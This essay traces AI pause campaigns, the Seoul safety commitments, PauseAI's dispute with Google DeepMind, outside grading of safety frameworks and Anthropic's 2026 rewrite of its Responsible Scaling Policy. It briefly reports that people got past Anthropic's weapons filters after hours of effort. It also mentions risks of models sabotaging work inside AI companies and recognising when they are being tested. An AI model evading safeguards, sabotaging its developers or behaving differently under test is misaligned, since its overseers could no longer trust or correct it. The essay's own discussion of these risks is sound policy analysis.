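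A country that broke the rules, whether or not it had joined the treaty, could face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its AI facilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members would not have to enforce the ban against outsiders themselves, but would have to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures by others. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

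A company can decide not to train a model, but it cannot inspect a rival's data centre, stop a competitor's research or take away the chips of a country that refuses to cooperate. According to Scher and colleagues, even if the whole United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Anthropic's board could also amend the company's policy by itself, whereas changes to the treaty's main text would need consensus on a council initially made up of the United States and China.

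The treaty has no end date, and its drafters think it might have to last for decades, which makes it closer to a stop than a pause. They suggest conditions for lifting it, including an alignment research field with years of proven success, and protection against theft and misuse. A commenter on *An International Agreement* still listed the lack of an exit plan among the main points in dispute, along with the worry that a thirty-year halt might end in a sudden burst of progress. The commenter did not find the second worry decisive, because a world able to choose a slow transition could choose one after the halt.

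### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, was much shorter and attracted far more attention. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports development and scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably".

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Steve Bannon. They also included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, which called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. The total later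 passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

Neither the Statement nor the introduction above it mentions company safety policies. The introduction's only point about AI companies is that many of the leading ones want to build superintelligence. In its press release, the institute complained that companies were pursuing dangerous technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent", though about a dozen had published scaling policies by then.

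Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, the Statement does not limit training compute or call for an immediate halt to the largest training runs. It also does not specify who would decide that a company was developing superintelligence or who would enforce the ban. This vagueness probably made it easier for people with very different politics to sign. However, its conditions for lifting the ban are stricter than those in a scaling policy, because a company cannot meet them by passing its own tests.

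### PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI wanted every UN member state to sign a treaty. Its October 2024 proposal would ban training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and require an international agency to approve smaller runs, perhaps from a billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which the ban begins. PauseAI expected that a potentially superintelligent system might eventually cost only a few thousand dollars to train. A year before MIRI's draft, it therefore suggested considering limits on the publication of training algorithms and on advances in hardware. In the meantime, it wanted governments to ban training on copyrighted material and hold developers liable for crimes committed with their models. The proposal does not mention scaling policies, although PauseAI protested against companies it thought had broken their safety promises.

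ControlAI, which had campaigned against scaling policies in 2023, addressed *A Narrow Path* to policymakers in 2024. The plan calls first for national laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then for international institutions to keep those controls in place, and then for research into AI that people can control.

In March 2025, ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) recommended a new regulator to the White House. Developers would need a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and data centres would need one if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, about the capacity of a hundred H100s. The regulator could ban dangerous capabilities, such as escaping onto other networks or improving other AI systems, even in models below the compute threshold. ControlAI said these bans were partly inspired by the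 risk thresholds that governments had agreed in Seoul to identify. ControlAI thus kept the capability triggers of scaling policies but gave the decision to a public authority.

The Existential Risk Observatory, another campaign group, also turned to governments for a conditional pause. Its *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposed a treaty under which countries would pause AI if government safety institutes found the risks unacceptable.

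ControlAI sought support directly from lawmakers. Its plan, set out in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, was to write policies against superintelligence, then explain them to everyone with a role in making law and ask each person to take a position. In a pilot of less than three months, more than 20 British parliamentarians backed its campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians backed it, 93 of them at Westminster, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

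Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, took such results as proof that politicians were willing to listen to direct warnings about extinction. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) counted 112 signatories and also cited two House of Lords debates in January 2026. A critic replied that only 35 of the signatories sat in the 650-seat House of Commons. He looked up five of them and found just one speaking about superintelligence.

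The text they signed is also milder than ControlAI's own programme. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but asks the government only for the binding regulation of powerful AI that it had promised. So although many politicians have signed a warning about superintelligence, they would not necessarily vote for a ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has since introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes.

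### Why they left company policies aside

The groups do not explain in their main proposals why they pass over scaling policies, but their other arguments suggest several reasons. The one they state most clearly is that one company cannot bind its rivals. PauseAI made this argument at its first protest and again in its 2024 proposal. Scher and colleagues argued that if only cautious actors stopped, the rest would continue toward superintelligence. Neither explicitly applied the argument to scaling policies, but it extends to them easily, because a company that keeps its promise of a conditional pause may have to stop alone.

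Another stated reason is limited attention. The Center for AI Safety made this argument directly about RSPs, though it was asking for regulation rather than a halt. Alfour made it about capability evaluations and company safety teams, which he said drew money and talented people away from informing lawmakers. He wrote that most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence or the danger of extinction, and that campaigners should consider practical compromises only after informing them. MIRI said it had to choose its projects carefully because its communications team was small, but it did not name scaling policies as something it had given up.

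When MIRI worried about diluting its message, it was referring to legislation and public statements. We can only infer from its conduct that the same worry also kept it from campaigning for better scaling policies. ControlAI may have stayed silent on these policies simply because Miotti and Wasil had already called voluntary commitments inappropriate and insufficient in 2023, and it saw no need to repeat the argument.

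### Objections to working only on governments

The treaties these groups wanted seemed a long way off. Scher and colleagues conceded that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They proposed building up to one in stages, starting with a joint declaration and exchanges of information. They also listed things governments could do immediately, such as tracking chips and setting up hotlines. These steps do not depend on developers' scaling policies.

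Signing a treaty might not be enough either. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* draws on China's record in technology, finance and energy to show how enforcement could fail inside the country. ControlAI's plan relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", which would be hard to achieve in China. MIRI's draft depends less on domestic enforcement because it lets the United States and China use their own intelligence services to check on each other, although neither could be sure of finding everything.

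If a treaty is unlikely, ignoring scaling policies could be a mistake. By the previous section's calculation, a group that stays silent doesn't lower the chance of a halt, as endorsing something weaker would. But it also does nothing to improve the policies or get more companies to adopt them, which matters a great deal if no halt comes.

Silence on company policies could also leave companies to write the rules that governments later adopt. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argued that safety standards commonly develop this way. Airlines first adopted safety practices voluntarily, and these later became the basis for federal regulation. Campos had used aviation to make the opposite point, that such improvement takes decades and many crashes. Even if the process is slow, whoever writes the first version may have a lasting influence. OpenAI's *A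 blueprint for a federal framework* lists developers' voluntary commitments among the existing building blocks of a frontier safety framework. Campaigners who want a framework built on something else have to say what is wrong with these commitments, and ControlAI did more of that in 2023 than it did later.

A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter argued that if advocates persuade companies to adopt RSPs and then dismiss them as meaningless, companies have less reason to agree to the next request. The reader added that voluntary promises are harder to abandon than critics assume, because a company that breaks one may lose the trust of its staff and the public, or face claims that it misled customers or shareholders.

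Others objected to what they thought PauseAI was asking for. In an online discussion of why safety researchers did not support the group, one commenter wrote that many of them opposed unilateral pauses by relatively responsible companies, though many favoured government action to slow AI. This was his impression, not a survey finding. The objection also does not fit well with PauseAI's written proposal, since the group does not expect companies to pause alone.

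Another participant compared the campaign to the anti-nuclear movement. In his view, that movement had done great harm by obstructing nuclear power, since power stations were easier to stop than weapons. A pause campaign could make the same mistake if the companies most responsive to public pressure were also the most careful. His opponent pointed out that the world's nuclear stockpile had fallen to about a sixth of its 1986 peak, but guessed that the collapse of the Soviet Union had contributed more to the decline than the protesters had.

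## 2024 and 2025: holding companies to what they had promised

In June 2025 PauseAI held its largest protest so far, over safety promises that Google had made voluntarily. The group did not expect companies to pause alone, and it did not see those promises as a plan for making AI safe. But it thought a company should keep its word to governments, and that breaking it strengthened the case for binding law.

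### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, or scaling policy, before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.

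The text, available in full as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Five of them matter most here:

| Paragraph | What the companies promised | Discretion they kept |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks, including before deployment | Tests during training and outside evaluations only "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | Each company sets its own, with government input "as appropriate" |
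| IV | To continue only if the remaining risk is below the thresholds and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all | Each company judges the risk itself |
| VII | To tell the public how they are carrying this out | They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders, such as governments, help to assess the risks | "If at all", and with no deadline |

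Paragraph IV is a conditional pause, and the UK government featured it prominently in its announcement. But outsiders would find it very hard to prove a breach, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach, as long as they explained the change publicly.

There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British government test models before release, but three had yet to provide access, according to a Politico report cited the following month in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

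### PauseAI's campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, although it said the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Within days it had opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. The timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, with some details from press reports, runs as follows:

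- On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental".
- On 9 April, Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release. It did not answer direct questions about whether the British government's AI Security Institute had taken part.
- On 16 April, Google published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. The card had a brief section on safety and did not mention outside testers.
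- On 28 April, Google added 17 pages of test results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It now mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I by reporting its tests late and at first omitting any external ones. It also accused the company of explicitly violating paragraph VIII, because Google would not tell reporters whether governments had taken part in the testing.

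The group demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its future safety reports, and state for every release which government agencies and other outsiders tested the model and when. On 30 June, protesters took these demands to Google DeepMind's London headquarters. PauseAI had expected more than 100 people.

PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) accepted that existing models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. But if companies could ignore their promises while the risks were fairly low, the group saw little hope of holding them to account when the risks were existential.

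PauseAI volunteers then emailed their MPs to gather support for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive with the same three demands. It came out on 29 August with 60 signatories, later 63, from more than ten parties. Only 14 sat in the House of Commons, and the rest sat in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust" and rejected its defence that the release was experimental, since anyone on the internet could use the model.

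### Google's answer

Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks by the AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

Google DeepMind also gave TIME the information it had withheld from Fortune in April. It had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and with the AI Security Institute, but the institute received the model only after its release. This was worse than anything the letter alleged, because the institute could not have used its testing to warn against the release.

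The disclosure is the clearest result of the campaign, which probably prompted it, since TIME was reporting on the letter. In the replies that TIME and Fortune printed, Google neither defined deployment nor gave a timetable for future reports. The campaign also does not appear to have brought British legislation any closer. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said before the 2024 election that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

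Whether Google broke its commitments depends on how strictly one reads them. In an online discussion of the letter, one critic pointed out that the promise to report a model's capabilities set no deadline. He also thought public release was a bad moment to focus on, because most of the risk comes from models companies use internally. A defender of the letter replied that Google had promised to assess risks before deployment, and that its late report and the institute's late access both suggested it had not done so thoroughly. The critic then accepted that, on balance, Google had not fully complied, but said he might not care much about these particular commitments.

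The defender's inference is reasonable but not certain. Google said it had tested the model before release, and a late report does not prove otherwise. The charge under paragraph VIII is stronger, because Google had plainly declined to explain the government's role. But paragraph VIII sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it complied in August, five months after the release.

Other companies had done as badly or worse. When the letter appeared, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card, and had declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it said the model was not a frontier model. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said his group had chosen Google because it was nearby. The defender of the letter added that Google had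 a comparatively good reputation and that few people knew about the violation. These are sensible reasons, but they mean that the letter put pressure on a company that was more open than some of its rivals.

### The hunger strikes

A week after the letter, Guido Reichstadter was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet were on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's in London. All three feared that the race to build more powerful AI could cause human extinction, but they did not all make the same demand.

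In the statements by Sheremet, Trazzi and himself, Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions", to help repair the harm they had already done, and to do everything in their power to end the race. He did not mention Anthropic's RSP or make his demands conditional on what other companies did.

Trazzi's demand, reproduced in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), was much narrower. He asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so". Sheremet asked for the same statement and planned to stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi ended his strike after about a week, when he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to stop. Sheremet and Reichstadter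 continued.

The promise that Trazzi and Sheremet wanted depends on what a company's rivals agree to, whereas the conditional pause in a scaling policy depends on the company's own test results. This answers the usual objection that a careful company would only lose its place to a careless one.

A promise to halt only if other companies do is also easy to make. One sceptic of hunger strikes thought the demand clever because DeepMind could accept it and give up almost nothing, since the other companies would not agree to halt, and its acceptance would be excellent publicity for the pause campaign. Another commenter thought such a promise useless without government action, and wanted the strikers to ask the companies to call on governments to stop everyone.

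Hassabis came close to accepting in January 2026. At Davos, a Bloomberg journalist asked whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up, if every other big AI company were willing. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports his reply as "I think so." No evidence links his answer to the strike, and an answer to a hypothetical question is not a company policy. But campaigners used it. In February, PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people had marched through London to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause, as a first step toward binding international rules. The organisers of a San Francisco march in March said that Hassabis had taken the first step and asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to follow.

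By July 2026, Hassabis was calling for an American watchdog that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed having the option to slow or pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that these statements bind the companies very little, because they would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Nobody can accuse a company of breaking such a promise until all the others have agreed to stop. None of the companies offered to go first, or said what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

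### Grading the policies

Campaigners cannot hold a company to its scaling policy without knowing what the policy commits it to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) was the most detailed attempt to find out. The team worked at SaferAI, which had rated such policies before, and included Siméon Campos, who had compared scaling policies with nuclear safety standards in 2023.

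They scored twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave quotations from the policy, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18 per cent.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best answer any company had given on each criterion. If one company scored 80 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 20 and 60, their averages would be 45 and 40, but a company that copied the better answer on each would score 80 and 60, an average of 70. For the real policies, the peer ceiling was 54 per cent, three times the median.

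| Part of the policy | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

This helps campaigners, because a company that calls a commitment impractical has to explain why a competitor has already made it. The argument is strongest on governance, where companies could adopt more of their peers' practices, and weakest on risk analysis, where even the best answers are poor. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, which Campos had considered the most serious gap two years earlier.

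The scores measure written commitments, so a company that does more than it promises will look worse than it is. They also depend on a standard that Campos and colleagues had proposed themselves. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low marks may be natural when a young field is compared with industries that have managed risk for decades.

Their findings about wording matter more for the tactic of holding companies to their promises. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps, including a pause, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risks relative to those of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would often struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

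The Future of Life Institute grades the companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June. These are the overall grades and two of the six areas:

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
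| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Every company did worse on existential safety than on its safety framework, except those that failed both. The reviewers called the companies' efforts to prevent an existential catastrophe "entirely inadequate".

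The index is not neutral, because the reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the indicators included whether a company's leaders had endorsed the institute's own Statement on Superintelligence and whether the company had answered the institute's survey. But the most important finding for pause advocates does not depend on the grades: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as they approached their danger thresholds, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to reverse its February 2026 withdrawal and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding".

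### Asking for less than a pause

One objection to campaigning for compliance is that it makes compliance look sufficient. An official who hears Google criticised for publishing a report late may conclude that the problem is solved once the report appears. Leahy and Alfour made a similar accusation against supporters of scaling policies in 2023, complaining that people who wanted a halt were publicly asking for less.

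PauseAI was open about both its long-term and its immediate aims. On the page announcing its protest, it wrote that its "ultimate goal is a moratorium on frontier AI development" until developers can ensure that advanced systems will be safe, and that it needed basic accountability immediately. Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for real regulation instead. The group also expected that holding Google to account would make future regulation easier to pass.

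The parliamentarians' letter was less explicit. Its signatories cited estimates of a 10 per cent or greater chance of human extinction, but they asked only for definitions, timetables and the names of testers, and did not mention a pause or a new law. This probably helped PauseAI find 63 signatories, but it means their signatures are not evidence of support for a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem better, because it asks companies to restore their promises but also gives even the best of them a D+ for existential safety.

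A more serious limit is that the tactic can enforce only some kinds of promise. PauseAI's case was strongest on paragraph VIII, because outsiders can see whether a company has said who tested its model. To make an equally strong case on paragraph IV, the promise closest to what it wants, PauseAI would have needed access to Google's own risk assessments. And when a company openly withdraws a promise to pause, campaigners can accuse it of retreating but no longer of breaking its word.

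Laws can fine companies for breaking their promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their policies and, according to Stelling and colleagues, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, and a company with a precise policy risks more fines than one with a vague policy. Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to be vague by prescribing what a policy must contain. The European Union has started to do so through its Code of Practice, whose signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

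## February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a complete rewrite of its RSP that no longer committed the company to halt when its safeguards fell behind its models. Nine months earlier, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew this commitment openly, whereas PauseAI had accused Google of quietly breaking a promise. People from both sides of the 2023 debate then argued about whether the withdrawal was a breach and whose strategy it discredited.

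### Earlier amendments

Anthropic had been loosening the policy since its first year. In October 2024, version 2.0 extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It also dropped the sixfold margin in effective compute because, the company said, nobody could yet predict how large the margin needed to be. A model's ability to survive and replicate by itself had previously triggered stronger safeguards, but now triggered only more tests. Anthropic also admitted that it had not met every requirement of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do.

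In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before it had a model at the level below, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). That promise was supposed to ensure that ASL-4 was defined before Anthropic had an ASL-3 model. In May 2025, version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

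Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and none altered the pause clause. But a promise to stop until the safeguards are ready is hard to enforce at a level where the company has barely specified them.

### Plans for the company and recommendations for the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the withdrawal as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

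The previous policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the American government to act. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on 1 April that under version 3.0 Anthropic does not have to wait for another developer to pass such a threshold first.

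The rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every developer ought to do:

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
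| Helping expert teams to make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend safeguards of that strength to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Opportunities for a model to commit serious sabotage, for instance inside an AI company | Report on the models' abilities and inclinations and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that the models will not do so |
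| Automating or dramatically speeding up research, including AI research | Ambitious security projects, complete logs of critical development work, systematic tests of alignment | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations on known weapons and sabotage. It makes no such forecast for new weapons, and for automated research it says it cannot guarantee safety by itself. So the company's plans fall furthest short of its recommendations where it sees the greatest danger.

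The recommendations ask developers to argue that their systems are safe, whereas earlier versions listed the controls for each level. Miotti and Wasil made a similar demand in 2023, when they called for companies to carry the burden of proof. Anthropic now agrees that third parties should decide which arguments are good enough, preferably backed by national regulation. But it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations, and no regulator yet requires other developers to follow them.

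### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Two new documents are meant to partly replace the old promise. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable. It grades its own progress and can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken one merely because it failed to reach it.

One goal was to build a system that finds ways around the company's filters against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company measured the result itself by comparing the system's findings on its biological weapons filters with what outsiders had found between April and September.

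Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. In each one it assesses the danger that remains after safeguards and has to explain why the benefits of its models justify that danger. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, it has to describe those rivals and what it has done to bring about regulation. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trustees therefore have a veto in the situation the rewrite was designed for, although the board can still amend the policy after only consulting them.

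Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the text forces the reports to be good. He hoped that outsiders would compare different companies' reports and embarrass those that wrote poor ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is detailed. It devotes about 70 pages to the danger from misaligned models, builds its case from eight separate claims and lists ways it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

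Outside review of a report is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that dramatically accelerates research, and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete text and may publish criticism that reveals no confidential information. Karnofsky would have liked a lower threshold but said the company had little experience with such reviews and had not yet settled who could do them. In April, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to demand a review and approve the reviewers.

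### When the company would still delay

Appendix A of the new policy contains what remains of the conditional pause. It covers three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
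- **All close competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will delay until it matches their precautions.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic expects a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is also the race that pause advocates fear most. Neither of its promises to delay covers that situation. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Both promises depend on clear or strong evidence about competitors, so uncertainty usually leaves the company free to continue.

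The first RSP made a halt depend on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, which the company could at least examine, while the new one makes it depend on information that other companies keep secret. The new provision resembles the promise that the hunger strikers wanted from Google DeepMind, but they had asked for a public statement that might help to bring about a joint halt. Karnofsky described Appendix A as a signal of intentions and thought its benefits and drawbacks were both small.

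After readers asked about the wording, version 3.1 clarified in April that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. This wording tells outsiders something about Anthropic's attitude, but they could not use it to show that the company had broken its policy.

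### Anthropic's account of what worked

Anthropic now says the first RSP was meant to force the company to build safeguards, encourage rivals to copy them, create agreement about when AI had become dangerous, and prepare the way for governments to impose the measures that no company could manage alone.

Anthropic counts the first two as successes. To comply with ASL-3, it developed filters that block help with weapons, which it could run at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic also credits the policies with helping to inform new laws that require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.

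The hope for agreement failed mainly because the test results were inconclusive. By 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But these results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Tests of research ability had the same problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

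In 2023, ARC Evals and Christiano had counted on being able to recognise when models became dangerous. Anthropic instead went through a long period in which it could not show either that its models were safe or that they were dangerous. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but it did not think its own uncertainty would persuade anyone else to act.

Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and became more interested in competitiveness. The next safeguards looked unattainable for a single firm. Anthropic cites a report in which the think tank RAND says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet it easily, but said this would defeat the purpose.

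### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky attributed the change more to flaws in the policy's design than to recent politics. He had been pushing for it since February 2025 and thought it overdue. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the models from state-backed attackers in that time without halting development, possibly for years, or putting so much effort into security that it would have much the same effect.

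He did not think Anthropic should pause alone. He argued that some companies close to the frontier did not want to slow down and would treat its absence as an opportunity. Without convincing evidence of danger, a company that stopped would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He thought halting alone might become right in some future circumstances, but did not trust himself to define them in advance.

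The threat of a pause also gave the company a reason to understate its models' capabilities. Karnofsky, a supporter of the original idea, felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because the opposite finding could have done the company great damage. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Any conditional pause creates the same pressure when the company that would have to stop also interprets the tests. One way to relieve it is to remove the threat of a pause. Another, which Soares proposed in 2023, is to have independent assessors estimate the risk.

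Karnofsky credited the old policy with real achievements, above all making Anthropic's models harder to misuse. That had required many departments to cooperate on something most of them would not otherwise have prioritised. He was less sure that the result justified the effort. He also suspected that the push for security had favoured a few measures for protecting model weights over duller work with broader benefits.

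Habryka was more sceptical, estimating in the comments on Karnofsky's essay that someone could get past any model's protections in about ten hours. Another commenter replied that his example concerned a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had explicitly excluded from the filters' scope. One of the people behind that example agreed, but added that they had later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work, and that the weakness had since been fixed. Habryka said he might be wrong. The exchange suggests that the filters are a real obstacle to casual misuse but a much smaller one to a determined group.

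### The bets of 2023

The outcomes so far favour the modest predictions over the ambitious ones:

| Bet in 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The policies will make companies build safeguards | Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and some other companies now run similar filters against biological weapons |
| Rivals will adopt policies of their own | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, but both later weakened their promises to pause |
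| Transparency laws will build on the policies | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice call for published or official risk frameworks |
| Companies will keep the promise to pause until governments take over | Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 |
| Governments will set binding limits on scaling | In February 2026, Karnofsky saw nothing close to a law that would require a pause |

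Hubinger's plan needed the last two bets to succeed, and he now accepts that people should put less faith in it. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, he wrote that his argument had always depended on the policies becoming regulation, which he now considered "extremely unlikely to happen". He added that version 3.0 relies on transparency instead. The reviewer who revisited Hubinger's 2023 essay in early 2025 had already concluded that voluntary policies were not pauses done right.

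Karnofsky's prediction that the companies' standards would set a minimum for the law is harder to assess. Political support turned out to be weak, and laws followed what companies were already doing. He now thinks legislators care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry, and find it much easier to require what developers already do.

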